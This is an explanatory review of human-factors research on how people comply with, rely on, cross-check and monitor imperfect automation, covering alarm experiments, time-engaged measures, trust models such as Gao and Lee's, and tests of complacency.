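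Reliance on a system's inaction is easier to observe in a task where the person can act before the system does. Boubin, Rusnock and Bindewald (2017), in *Quantifying Compliance and Reliance Trust Behaviors to Influence Trust in Human-Automation Teams*, used a game in which 36 people directed spaceships to planets. If a player did not draw a route for a ship within two seconds, the software drew one. They counted waiting for the software as reliance and leaving its route unchanged as compliance. When the software imitated the player's own style, players let it draw 69.5 percent of the first routes and kept 79.3 percent of the routes it drew. When it drew wavy routes that might miss the planet, the figures were 59.5 and 63.8 percent. However, a player who let two seconds pass may have been busy with another ship rather than relying on the software.

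### Are compliance and reliance independent?

If people responded only to the relevant odds, compliance and reliance would be independent. When an alarm sounds, the relevant odds are how often alarms are true, which misses don't affect. When the system is silent, they are how often silence is wrong, which false alarms don't affect. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

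Dixon and colleagues tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to steady a drifting ball while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but sounded for only 8 of the 40 failures.

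The misses had the predicted effect. Participants with the miss-prone alarm responded to its true alerts in 0.37 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds), so misses had not reduced their compliance. They also caught 95 percent of the failures that the alarm missed, which shows that they were watching the gauge. False alarms affected both behaviours. They slowed the response to true alerts to 1.69 seconds, and participants with the false-alarm-prone system also steered worse than those with the perfect one while the alarm was silent. These participants were apparently watching the gauge during silence, although they had no need to because their alarm never missed a failure.

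This effect did not show up in the conditional rate. When the alarm was silent and nothing was wrong, participants refrained from reporting a failure in 92 percent of trials with the false-alarm-prone system and 93 percent with the perfect one. Only their steering suggested they used the silent periods differently.

Steering is indirect evidence, though. The false-alarm-prone system sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so participants who trusted its silence might still have looked at the gauge between alarms to prepare for the next one. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation, but note that these participants then took longer to decide, whereas preparation should have made them faster.

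Another possible flaw in earlier experiments, including the one just described, is that the alarm made only one kind of error, which may have made the difference between alarms and silence unusually obvious. To address this, Wiczorek and colleagues used cues that made both kinds of error. They had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue indicated "threat" or a green cue indicated "no threat", and both were sometimes wrong. Blocks without cues supplied the baseline for the criterion measure.

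For two groups, red cues were right 90 percent of the time, while green cues were right 75 percent of the time in one group and 95 percent in the other. Compliance was above zero in both groups and did not differ significantly between them. For the other two groups, green cues were right 90 percent of the time, while red cues were right 75 percent of the time in one group and 95 percent in the other. Participants relied on green cues when red cues were right 95 percent of the time, but their reliance was not distinguishable from zero when red cues were right 75 percent of the time.

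This is the same asymmetry that Dixon and colleagues found, but with a different task and a measure corrected for the baseline. However, with 15 people in each group, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest effect of misses on compliance. A green cue is also an explicit message, so people may respond to it differently than they do to silence. Individual reliance scores are rough because they depend on targets that followed a green cue. Green cues were right 90 percent of the time, so there were only about four or five such targets in a block of 100 images.

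In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots steered while a system warned them of approaching aircraft. When the system gave more false alarms, the pilots complied less but steered better, which seems to contradict the finding on false alarms. However, the lower alarm threshold that raised false alarms from 10 to 16 also cut misses from 10 to 4. With fewer misses, the pilots had less reason to watch the traffic display when the alarm was silent, which could have outweighed any general distrust that the false alarms caused. Dixon and colleagues had compared two systems that never missed, so their result better isolates the effect of false alarms.

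It is less clear why false alarms should reduce reliance on silence. They may do more than misses to make people distrust a system, because a false alarm is hard to overlook while a miss may go unnoticed. But the students in the digit experiment saw a cue on every trial and learned at once whether their own answer was right, which should have made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a danger more than raising a false alarm, and so stop relying on silence at the first sign that a system is unreliable. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey that Schuler describes, blind compliance fell by about 25 percent when the accuracy of alarms dropped from 90 to 70 percent. A smaller drop in the accuracy of silence, from 98 to 93 percent, reduced blind reliance by as much.

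The two behaviours are thus distinct but not fully independent. False alarms, like misses, can lower the rate of reliance on silence, so a low rate does not by itself show that people have noticed misses.

### Cross-checking as a third response

People can also check an alarm before they respond to it. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, made such checks visible by putting the evidence on a separate screen. Their 41 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while an aid announced "danger" or "safe". To check four photographs for a person, they had to switch away from the steering screen. The aid was right in 70 percent of its alarms and 84 percent of its "safe" messages.

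The researchers counted only *blind* compliance and *blind* reliance, meaning that the participant followed the aid without looking at the photographs. Over the four quarters of the 100 trials, average blind reliance rose from 44 to 65 percent. Blind compliance rose too:

| Quarter | Average blind compliance | People above 90% | People below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29% | 4 | 19 |
| Second | 42% | 8 | 16 |
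| Third | 53% | 15 | 14 |
| Fourth | 54% | 16 | 15 |

By the end of the experiment, 31 of the 41 participants followed either nearly all of the alarms or almost none, so few were close to the final average of 54 percent. Participants steered better as the experiment went on, but their scores for detecting people in the photographs stayed much the same, which suggests that they used the aid mainly to free time for steering.

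Schuler and Yang call blind compliance below 10 percent "extreme disuse". But this group would include a participant who looked at the photographs after every alarm as well as one who ignored every alarm. Looking at the photographs is hardly disuse, since the alarm prompted the person to look.

In a later experiment with 125 people and the same task, Schuler counted three responses to an alarm: following it blindly, ignoring it and cross-checking it. Five groups of 25 had aids of different accuracy. The results for three of the groups show how the responses changed (some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding):

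| Alarms that were true | Quarter | Followed blindly | Ignored | Cross-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | First | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 18% | Fourth | 6% | 36% | 59% |
| 46% | First | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| 46% | Fourth | 29% | 5% | 65% |
| 67% | First | 34% | 2% | 65% |
| 67% | Fourth | 54% | 2% | 44% |

In the first quarter, participants whose alarms were mostly false complied blindly with 26 percent of them. A two-way count would record the other 74 percent as rejections, but the participants ignored only 8 percent and checked the rest. By the fourth quarter they ignored 36 percent, so they had begun to reject the alarms. Participants with the most accurate alarms also checked less over time, but they replaced checking with blind compliance. A decline in checking can therefore accompany either more compliance or less.

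In this task, participants scored about four points fewer for steering in trials where they checked the photographs, and a correct answer about the danger earned at most five points. They would have earned more on average by either following every alarm or ignoring every alarm, whichever was right more often. In settings such as hospitals, where a missed danger can kill someone, the same amount of checking could be well worth the time.

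Many experiments record only whether the final response matched the alarm, so they can't show whether people checked the alarm before responding. In a meta-analysis of 22 studies, Schuler found average rates of 44 percent for blind compliance, 59 percent for cross-checking and 74 percent for agreement where it was unclear whether people had checked. These averages come from different sets of studies, so they need not add up to 100 percent. Across the studies, people followed alarms blindly more often, and checked them less, when the alarms were more accurate.

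Agreement also rises with accuracy, but partly because people who check the alarms find more of them to be true. In the first quarter of the experiment with 125 people, one group's alarms were true 18 percent of the time and another's were true 67 percent of the time. Both groups checked about two-thirds of their alarms, and they followed 26 and 34 percent, respectively, without checking. If everyone who checked then answered correctly, they would agree with a checked alarm only when it was true. Agreement would be 26 + 66 × 0.18, or 38 percent, in the first group and 34 + 65 × 0.67, or 78 percent, in the second. The groups would differ by 40 percentage points in agreement, although they differed by only 8 points in how often they followed an alarm without checking it.

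## How is a change in reliance over time measured?

For systems that control something continuously, such as cruise control, researchers usually measure reliance as the time-engaged share, which is the share of time the person has the automation switched on. The measure goes back to Lee and Moray's experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, published in 1992 and 1994. If an operator leaves the plant's heater on automatic for six minutes of a ten-minute run, the heater's time-engaged share is 60 percent.

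The choice of denominator matters as much here as it does in a count of decisions. Suppose a lane-keeping system works only on motorways, and a driver uses it for 15 minutes of a 60-minute journey that includes 20 minutes of motorway. The driver uses it for 25 percent of the journey, but for 75 percent of the time it is available. Averages over several controls can also mislead. If an operator runs one of the plant's two pumps automatically for the whole session, the other for half of it and the heater not at all, the average is 50 percent, which is accurate only for the second pump.

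A researcher can track a change in reliance by calculating the share separately for each trial or each block of decisions, as Schuler and Yang did with the four quarters of their alarm experiment. Tracking a change within a trial requires a measure that can vary from second to second.

### Running shares and moving windows

The running share, R(t), is the time engaged since the start divided by all the time that has passed:

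R(t) = (1/t) × Σ (end of each period of use − start of that period)

The sum covers only the periods when the automation was on. A period still under way at time t counts up to t. If a researcher instead numbers all the switching times in one sequence and adds up the differences between consecutive times, the sum also includes the periods when the automation was off. It then equals the time from the first switch-on to the last switch-off.

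Consider a driver who engages the automation for the first 60 seconds and then drives manually until 300 seconds have passed:

| Time | Running share, R(t) | Share of the last minute |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 120 s | 0.50 | 0 |
| 180 s | 0.33 | 0 |
| 240 s | 0.25 | 0 |
| 300 s | 0.20 | 0 |

The driver made one decision, at 60 seconds, and kept to it, but the running share falls for four minutes, as if the driver were gradually giving up on the system.

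The running share also becomes less sensitive to changes in behaviour as a trial goes on. If a driver who has used the automation continuously for a minute drives manually for ten seconds, R drops from 1 to 0.86. After ten minutes of continuous use, the same ten seconds lower it only to 0.98. Late in a trial, behaviour can therefore change a lot while the curve stays nearly flat.

The last column of the table uses a moving window, which divides the time engaged in the most recent 60 seconds by 60. Behaviour before the window doesn't affect the result, but the researcher has to choose the window's length. A 60-second window shows a sudden switch as a slope lasting a minute, because the old behaviour leaves the window gradually. A five-second window follows the switch closely, but for one person the result will nearly always be 0 or 1. With a group, the researcher can plot the percentage of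 people who have the automation on at each moment, without using a window.

Readers with only a published curve of R(t) can work out the recent share. The time engaged up to any moment is t × R(t), so the time engaged between two moments is the difference between their products. For the driver in the table, the time engaged between 240 and 300 seconds is 300 × 0.20 − 240 × 0.25, or zero.

### How often people switch, and for how long

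Three drivers can reach the same running share after 300 seconds in quite different ways:

| Use of the automation | Running share | Share of the last minute | Times switched on | Average period of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minute only | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 60 s |
| First 12 seconds of every minute | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5 | 12 s |
| Last minute only | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1 | At least 60 s |

The window separates these three drivers, but it would not distinguish the second from someone who drove manually for 288 seconds and then used the automation for the last 12, because both would have a share of 0.20 for the last minute. The second driver switched the automation on five times and the other would have done so once, so counting activations would distinguish them.

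The running share is the number of periods of use times their average length, divided by the total time, which for the second driver is 5 × 12 / 300. If that driver's share halved, they might have switched the system on half as often or kept it on half as long each time, and neither the running share nor the window would show which. Switching it on less often suggests reluctance to use the system at all, while switching it off sooner suggests that something happened during use.

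The third driver's period is listed as "at least" 60 seconds because the recording stopped while the automation was still on. Counting such periods as complete makes the average too short, especially for people who leave the automation on longest.

### An experiment with 16 drivers

In 2022, researchers applied the running share to data from 16 people in a driving simulator. The drivers had to follow another car at a safe distance and stay in their lane. Everyone first drove a trial without automation. In the other four trials, they could switch on either cruise control alone or cruise control with lane-keeping, each in a more reliable and a less reliable version. The less reliable versions were worse at returning to the right distance or lane after a disturbance such as a gust of wind. Drivers started each trial with 500 points and lost 2 for errors such as leaving the lane, 50 for hitting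 a vehicle and 100 for hitting a pedestrian.

The researchers also divided the drivers by their scores. Three drivers scored above 400 in all five trials, two scored below 300 in all five, and the other 11 fell into neither group. These are the mean running shares at the end of a trial:

| Automation | All 16 | Three high scorers | 11 others | Two low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only, more reliable | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
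| Speed and steering, more reliable | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Speed only, less reliable | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Speed and steering, less reliable | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

Overall, the drivers used the more reliable versions far more. But for about the first 50 seconds, the average share rose quickly in all four conditions and was slightly higher for the less reliable versions. After that, the shares for the less reliable versions fell steadily, while those for the more reliable ones stayed well above them. The researchers suggest that people started out using the automation without knowing how good it was, and needed about 50 seconds to find out.

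The date of the turning point is less certain than it looks because the curves are cumulative. When two running shares cross, drivers have used both systems for the same total time since the start. If the less reliable system was ahead until then, drivers must already have been using it less than the other for a while. The formula also produces part of the steep early rise. Someone who switches the automation on after ten seconds and leaves it on has a running share of 0.50 at 20 seconds, 0.80 at 50 seconds and 0.90 at 100 seconds, so the curve rises rapidly and then levels off.

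Drivers also used the speed-only version more than the one that controlled both speed and steering. The researchers give two explanations, either of which would produce the same shares: drivers may want more help when they have more left to do, or they may expect fewer serious mistakes from a system that does less.

The comparison by score is much weaker because it rests on three high scorers and two low scorers. High scorers switched the automation on and off more often than low scorers in three of the four conditions, and left it on for shorter periods. These differences were statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that low scorers may have relied inappropriately by keeping poor automation running. With the less reliable steering system, the two low scorers had a mean share of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so their individual shares must have differed by about half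 the trial or more, and neither was close to the mean.

Automation may not have caused their low scores, because they scored below 300 in every trial, including the one without automation. People who drive badly by hand may lose little by leaving even a poor system on.

### How one trial affects the next

In the pasteurisation experiments, Lee and Moray followed the same operators over many trials and asked them to rate their trust. They then fitted a time-series model, which predicts each value partly from the values before it. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reprint the resulting equation for trust. With the products multiplied out, it is

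trust now = 0.570 × last trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × last fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × last performance

where "last" refers to the previous trial. Trust runs from 1 to 10, performance is a percentage of the best possible, and the size of a fault has a code from 1 to 4.

Suppose a fault of size 4 lasts for three trials and performance stays the same throughout. In the first trial, trust falls by 0.740 × 4, or 2.96 points. In the second and third trials, it is 3.46 and 3.75 points below its original level. In the three trials after the repair, the gap shrinks to 0.95, 0.54 and 0.31 points. Most of the trust returns in the first trial without a fault, and the rest takes several more. A real fault would usually lower performance too, which would make the loss of trust larger.

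Moray explained to Raeth and Reising that values from two or more trials back did not improve the fit. Operators' last rating of trust already carried the effects of earlier trials, so this result does not show that they had forgotten those trials. Raeth and Reising nevertheless replaced the last value with a weighted average over a longer history when they adapted the equation for fighter pilots. They assumed that memory fades slowly in experienced pilots and fast in inexperienced ones, but they had no data from pilots to test this.

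An operator who distrusts the automation may still use it if they have even less confidence in their own control. Lee's (1992) dissertation on the same experiments, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias in a time-series model of use. The model accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results and showed that operators' biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation.

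These percentages are high, but some of the variance may be easy to explain. Operators in this plant seldom changed their settings, so their use of automation in one trial strongly predicts their use in the next. A model that accounts for each operator's habits can fit well even if trust contributes little. The evidence for trust and self-confidence would be stronger if they predicted the trials in which an operator switches.

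### Gao and Lee's model of switching

A time-series equation describes how the figures move together, but not the process that leads an operator from a fault to a decision. Gao and Lee (2006) propose a model of that process in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. Decision field theory describes how a person's preference builds up during deliberation until it is strong enough to settle a single choice. Gao and Lee extend it to a series of choices, each of which affects what the person learns before the next.

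The process begins with a belief about how capable the automation is. When the operator can observe its performance, the belief moves towards the true capability:

new belief = old belief + (true capability − old belief) / b

A display that conveys the capability perfectly has b = 1, while a large b means that the operator learns slowly. Trust then follows belief:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × new belief + random variation

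The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly trust changes. Trust matches the belief immediately when s is 1 and does not respond to it when s is 0. Self-confidence changes in the same way with the operator's belief about their ability to control the system by hand. Preference is trust minus self-confidence.

An operator using the automation switches to manual control when preference falls below a threshold, −θ, and switches back when it rises above θ. Between the two thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode, even if preference changes sign.

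An example without random variation shows the resulting delays most clearly. Suppose the automation's capability is 1.0 and the operator's is 0.7, giving the automation an advantage of 0.3, and preference has settled at 0.30. A fault then lowers the automation's capability to 0.2 for four steps, changing its advantage to −0.5. The operator sees each change immediately. Gao and Lee used θ = 0.27 and s = 0.5, which makes each new preference the average of the previous preference and the current advantage.

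| Step | Automation's advantage | Preference | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.3 | 0.30 | Automatic |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.10 | Automatic |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.30 | Manual |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.40 | Manual |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.45 | Manual |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.08 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.11 | Manual |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | Manual |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.25 | Manual |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.28 | Automatic |

The operator stops using the automation in the second step of the fault and resumes in the fifth step after the fault ends. Gao and Lee call this delay inertia. Part of it arises because preference keeps half of its old value at every step. The threshold causes the rest. Without it, the operator would switch whenever preference changed sign, leaving at step 1 and returning at step 6. Returning takes longer than leaving because the automation is only slightly better than the operator when it works, but much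 worse when it is faulty.

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a later version of the pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials. Half of them heard continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and the other half heard meaningless noise. Some encountered faults in the automatic control first, and others encountered faults in the manual control first. Every trial began in automatic mode, and operators could switch modes at any time.

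Most operators spent either all or none of a trial under automatic control. An average share of 60 percent would therefore mean that about six in ten operators used the automation throughout the trial, and hardly anyone used it 60 percent of the time. For this reason, Gao and Lee compared whole distributions of these shares rather than just averages. The model accounted for 74, 77, 77 and 79 percent of the variance in the four conditions.

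Those figures make the model look somewhat better than it is. Gao and Lee chose its settings partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, and each condition had only six people. They acknowledge that a good fit is not enough and that the model needs testing on other tasks.

Their tests of different settings are more informative, because they indicate which parts of the process are needed to fit the data. In the condition where the model fitted best, removing the threshold reduced the fit from 79 to 6 percent, because the simulated operators then switched back and forth within a trial. A threshold of 0.7 reduced it to 4 percent, because the operators never abandoned their first choice. But the fit was still 77 percent when trust followed belief at once (s = 1), and 80 percent with a perfectly clear display. The record of use therefore strongly supports some resistance to switching,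 but gives very little support to the idea that trust itself changes slowly. The evidence for slow trust comes mainly from the ratings, which correlated at 0.90 with the model's trust in that condition.

A threshold also makes the relation between attitudes and use steep. In Gao and Lee's simulations, the probability of using automatic control was close to

1 / (1 + e^(−5.13 × (difference + 0.09)))

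where the difference is trust minus self-confidence. At a difference of −0.5 the probability is 11 percent, at 0 it is 61 percent and at 0.5 it is 95 percent. A modest change in trust can thus reverse what an operator does, if trust and self-confidence were close to begin with. A much larger change may have no visible effect on someone who already trusts the system far more than themselves.

### Why people may not return after a failure

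The operator in the example returned to the automation because they could see that it had recovered. Gao and Lee point out that operators cannot always see this. Air traffic controllers can watch how a radar performs even when they do not accept its information, but someone who sorts copies by hand does not learn whether the photocopier's sorter now works.

In the model, an operator who cannot observe the unused automation can use only their last belief about its capability, which drifts slowly back towards their initial belief. In one of Gao and Lee's settings, the belief moves a fiftieth of the remaining distance at each step. If the operator in the table had initially believed the capability to be 1.0 and could no longer observe the automation after switching to manual control, they would need more than 160 steps to return to the automation. With the automation in view, they returned seven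 steps after switching. Random variation could make the operator return sooner in either case.

Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why earlier findings conflict. In Lee and Moray's plant, trust did not fully recover when a faulty pump controller improved, whereas participants in two other studies returned to the automation as soon as it worked again. The simulations reproduce both patterns, which makes the explanation plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varies what operators can see while holding the task constant.

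The mode in which a trial starts matters for the same reason. In the experiment Gao and Lee used, every trial started in automatic mode, so even operators who had rejected the automation briefly saw it working. If trials had started in manual mode, an operator could have avoided the automation for an entire day without learning that the fault was gone. The two starting modes might produce quite different shares for equally cautious people.

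People may also be slow to return to using automation because bad experiences affect them more than good ones. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) tracked trust after each interaction with an automated aid and found that failures changed trust more than successes did. Gao and Lee's model uses the same s for good and bad experiences, so it may predict too quick a recovery.

### Hidden states and individual baselines

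Another way to analyse repeated decisions is to assume that each person moves between a few hidden states, and to estimate those states from what the person does. Suppose someone is either confident in a system and uses it in 90 percent of decisions, or wary of it and uses it in 30 percent. If the two states are equally likely at first, a single use raises the probability that the person is confident to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 percent. If the system then fails, and this makes 40 percent of confident people wary and leaves wary people as they were, the probability falls to 0.75 × 0.6, or 45 percent. If the person then uses the system again, the probability rises to 71 percent.

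In a real analysis, the researcher estimates all of these percentages from the data. *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction* describes a model of this type in which the hidden states are trust and self-confidence, trained and validated on data from 340 participants. The model infers these states from both behaviour and self-reports, which it links to the two states in different ways so that the researcher can tell the states apart. Without the self-reports, the researcher could identify a state in which people use the automation a lot, but couldn't tell whether that state is trust.

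*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) combines the two approaches for automated driving. In its model, reliance is either on or off, while the driver's cognitive states vary continuously and follow different equations depending on whether the automation is active. This resembles Gao and Lee's idea that using a system changes what the person experiences next. Because the model is meant to describe the driver's overall engagement, it treats reliance as a single switch, even though a driver might turn on lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control separately.

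Researchers often only want to know whether something such as workload affects reliance. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, and an analysis that ignores this can show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose Ana accepts 90 percent of a system's proposals and Ben 30 percent, regardless of how busy they are. Ana makes 80 decisions when busy and 20 when not, while Ben makes 20 when busy and 80 when not. Together they accept 78 of 100 proposals when busy and 42 of 100 when not. Workload appears to raise reliance by 36 percentage points, although it affects neither person's reliance.

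Mixed-effects regression accounts for differences between people by estimating a separate baseline for each one, called a random intercept, along with the effects they share. With enough decisions per person, the estimate of the shared workload effect depends mainly on comparing each person's busy times with their own quiet times. The method also avoids treating 200 decisions by two people as if they came from 200 people.

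However, a random intercept does not account for the order of trials. Shuffling each person's trials would not change the estimates from a regression with only workload and a personal baseline. To detect learning or inertia, the model needs another predictor, such as the trial number or what the person did on the previous trial. If people also respond differently to workload, the model needs a separate workload effect for each person.

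### Choosing to use automation and accepting a prompt

The share of time that automation is engaged does not show who took the initiative. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, therefore measured reliance, delegation and compliance separately. Reliance was the share of time with the automation engaged, *delegation* was switching it on unprompted, and *compliance* was switching it on after the system suggested it.

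The participants were 17 US Army aviators, who each completed four trials of about five minutes. In each trial they had to keep a target centred with a joystick, manage resources, answer communications and monitor instruments, all at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to the automation, and a prompt appeared when their performance on a task fell too low. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent in the other two.

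With 17 people, four trials and four tasks, there were 68 opportunities to delegate each task:

| Task | Delegated unprompted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 of 68 | 87% |
| Tracking the target | 51 of 68 | 75% |
| Communications | 25 of 68 | 37% |
| Monitoring the instruments | 24 of 68 | 35% |

The aviators delegated the two tasks that needed continuous adjustment far more often than the others. Their compliance with prompts did not differ significantly by task, but they were more likely to comply when they reported a high workload. Workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they had followed a prompt and 15.9 when they had not. A single count of how often the aviators switched the automation on would have mixed these two patterns.

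Delegation and compliance were both associated with more time with the automation engaged. In the mixed-effects regressions, which gave each aviator a separate baseline, the coefficient was 0.309 for delegation and 0.193 for compliance. If reliance runs from 0 to 1, as it does in the researchers' graphs, the coefficients correspond to about 31 and 19 percentage points. Ranes and colleagues take the difference as a sign that people keep automation on longer when they have chosen it themselves.

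Timing could produce the same difference. Aviators could delegate a task from the start, whereas a prompt appeared only once performance had dropped. In a 300-second trial, someone who switches the automation on at the start and leaves it on has a share of 100 percent. Someone who switches it on when prompted at 150 seconds and leaves it on has a share of 50 percent, even though both kept it on for as long as they could. Comparing how long each period of automation use lasted, and how many ended because the aviator switched it off, would show whether choice itself makes a difference.

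More use of the automation was associated with better performance, with 1.06 more points for each additional 10 percent of time it was on. Use had no detectable effect on how demanding the aviators found the work. The researchers did not assign how much the aviators used the automation, so the association with performance could partly reflect when they chose to use it.

Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted any of the three behaviours. This conflicts with Lee's results and with the research that *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes, in which a combination of trust and self-confidence affected the decision to switch automation on. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because Ranes and colleagues did not measure self-confidence in a manual task, and in Gao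 and Lee's model trust has an effect only in comparison with that self-confidence. A study with 17 people could also easily miss a moderate effect.

The aviators' use of the automation did not differ significantly between 70 and 90 percent reliability either, whereas the drivers in the simulator used the more reliable systems nearly twice as much. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough. The aviators may also have had too little chance to notice the difference, with four tasks to manage and only about five minutes in each trial. The trial averages cannot distinguish these explanations, but a minute-by-minute record of use might. If the aviators were learning how reliable the automation was, their use at the two levels should have started out similar and then diverged.

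## What does monitoring show about reliance?

The aviators' records showed when the automation was on, but not whether they monitored it. Many researchers therefore measure monitoring too. They reason that people who let a system's output replace their own judgement don't need to look at the evidence behind it, so the less people check, the more they rely on the system. Researchers use the term *complacency* for what Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe as insufficient monitoring and checking of automated functions. In this sense complacency is a behaviour, whereas the complacency questionnaire of Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured an attitude.

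People can monitor automation more or less closely for reasons unrelated to how much they rely on it. A driver who trusts the lane-keeping system may stop watching the lane markings, but so may a driver who is arguing with a passenger. An operator may read every gauge because they distrust the automation or because they are following the manual. How serious this problem is depends on whether the researcher measured monitoring by planting failures for people to catch, recording which information they open, or tracking their eyes.

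### Catching planted failures

In a failure-detection test, the automation fails without warning and the researcher records the share of failures the person notices. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports such a test with 40 people in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine detected a constant percentage of the malfunctions, either high or low, throughout the four 30-minute sessions. For others, the percentage alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

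After about 20 minutes with the automation, people detected far fewer of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

People who had time to look could therefore see the failures easily enough. But if a low score appears only when other work competes for attention, it may show which task people put first rather than a belief that the automation needed no watching. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such studies, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) also conclude that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. They report it among experts as well as novices, and find that simple practice does not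 overcome it.

People can also score low on detection when they and the automation together miss few failures. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which an automated system detected 87, 98 or 99.7 percent of failures. People with a highly reliable system caught fewer of the failures it missed, and took longer to catch them. Suppose 1,000 failures occur. The 87 percent system misses 130, and if the person catches 60 percent of those, 52 go unnoticed. The 99.7 percent system misses three, so only three go unnoticed even if the person never looks. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon, which found that people and automation together did better as reliability rose, but did worse than people without automation when reliability was below about 70 percent.

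Very reliable systems also raise a practical problem, because an experiment of normal length may contain only one failure, in which case each person's score can only be 0 or 100 percent.

### Would an optimal observer have missed it too?

Moray and Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000. Someone with several tasks cannot watch everything at once, so even someone who divides their attention optimally will sometimes miss a failure. A missed failure is therefore evidence of complacency only if the person sampled the display less often than an optimal observer would have. They call optimal sampling "eutactic".

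To see how often an optimal observer would miss a failure, suppose a machine fails at random, on average 0.6 times an hour. Each check costs one point because it interrupts other work, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs two points. Someone who looks every *T* minutes makes 60/*T* checks an hour and notices a failure after *T*/2 minutes on average. The hourly cost is

60/*T* + 0.6 × 2 × *T*/2 = 60/*T* + 0.6*T*

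Suppose also that the experimenter counts a failure as detected only if the person reports it within four minutes:

| Time between checks | Cost of checking | Cost of unnoticed failures | Total per hour | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 | 3 | 15 | 80% |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 6 | 12 | 40% |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 12 | 15 | 20% |

The optimal observer checks every ten minutes, which wastes the least, and misses 60 percent of the failures. Someone who checks half as often is complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard and misses 80 percent. If an experimenter thinks a participant is equally likely to be either observer, seeing one missed failure raises the probability that the participant is the complacent one from 50 to only 57 percent. Someone who checks every five minutes has the best detection score but wastes as much as the complacent observer.

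If the machine becomes ten times more reliable, the optimal interval between checks rises to about 32 minutes, and an observer who checks at that interval detects only 13 percent of failures. Detection can therefore fall as automation improves, as it did in Bailey and Scerbo's experiment, even if no one becomes complacent.

The best strategy depends on the model, though. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns costs to the way people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, unlike the example above, the best strategy is the same at every level of reliability. When the researchers applied it to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored at a higher cost. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which does not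 fit the explanation that they had become complacent.

Any such model also needs an assumption about what people know. In the example, the optimal observer knows the failure rate, but a real participant must estimate it from a few hours' experience. A participant who has never seen the automation fail may check too rarely given the true failure rate, but often enough given the rate they could reasonably infer.

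### Recording which information people open

Sampling measures avoid part of this problem because they record checks directly instead of inferring them from a missed failure. They require the evidence to be hidden until the person asks for it, as the photographs were in Schuler's alarm experiments.

Much of this research uses AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When a fault occurs, an automated aid sounds an alarm and displays a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. The operator can order the repair at once or first click to see tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Every fault has its own symptoms, so the researchers can list the readings needed to verify each diagnosis. The verification score is the share of those readings that the operator opened before ordering a repair. The list gives the researchers a standard that does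 not depend on whether anyone missed a failure, which is their answer to Moray and Inagaki.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 23 engineering students run the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, but later failed to report two faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth and last. Participants opened an average of 60 percent of the relevant readings on the first nine faults. Seventy-four percent of participants followed the false diagnosis. They had opened 49 percent of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 89 percent for those who rejected it. The share of readings opened therefore distinguished the two groups while the aid was still working properly, which a failure-detection test cannot do.

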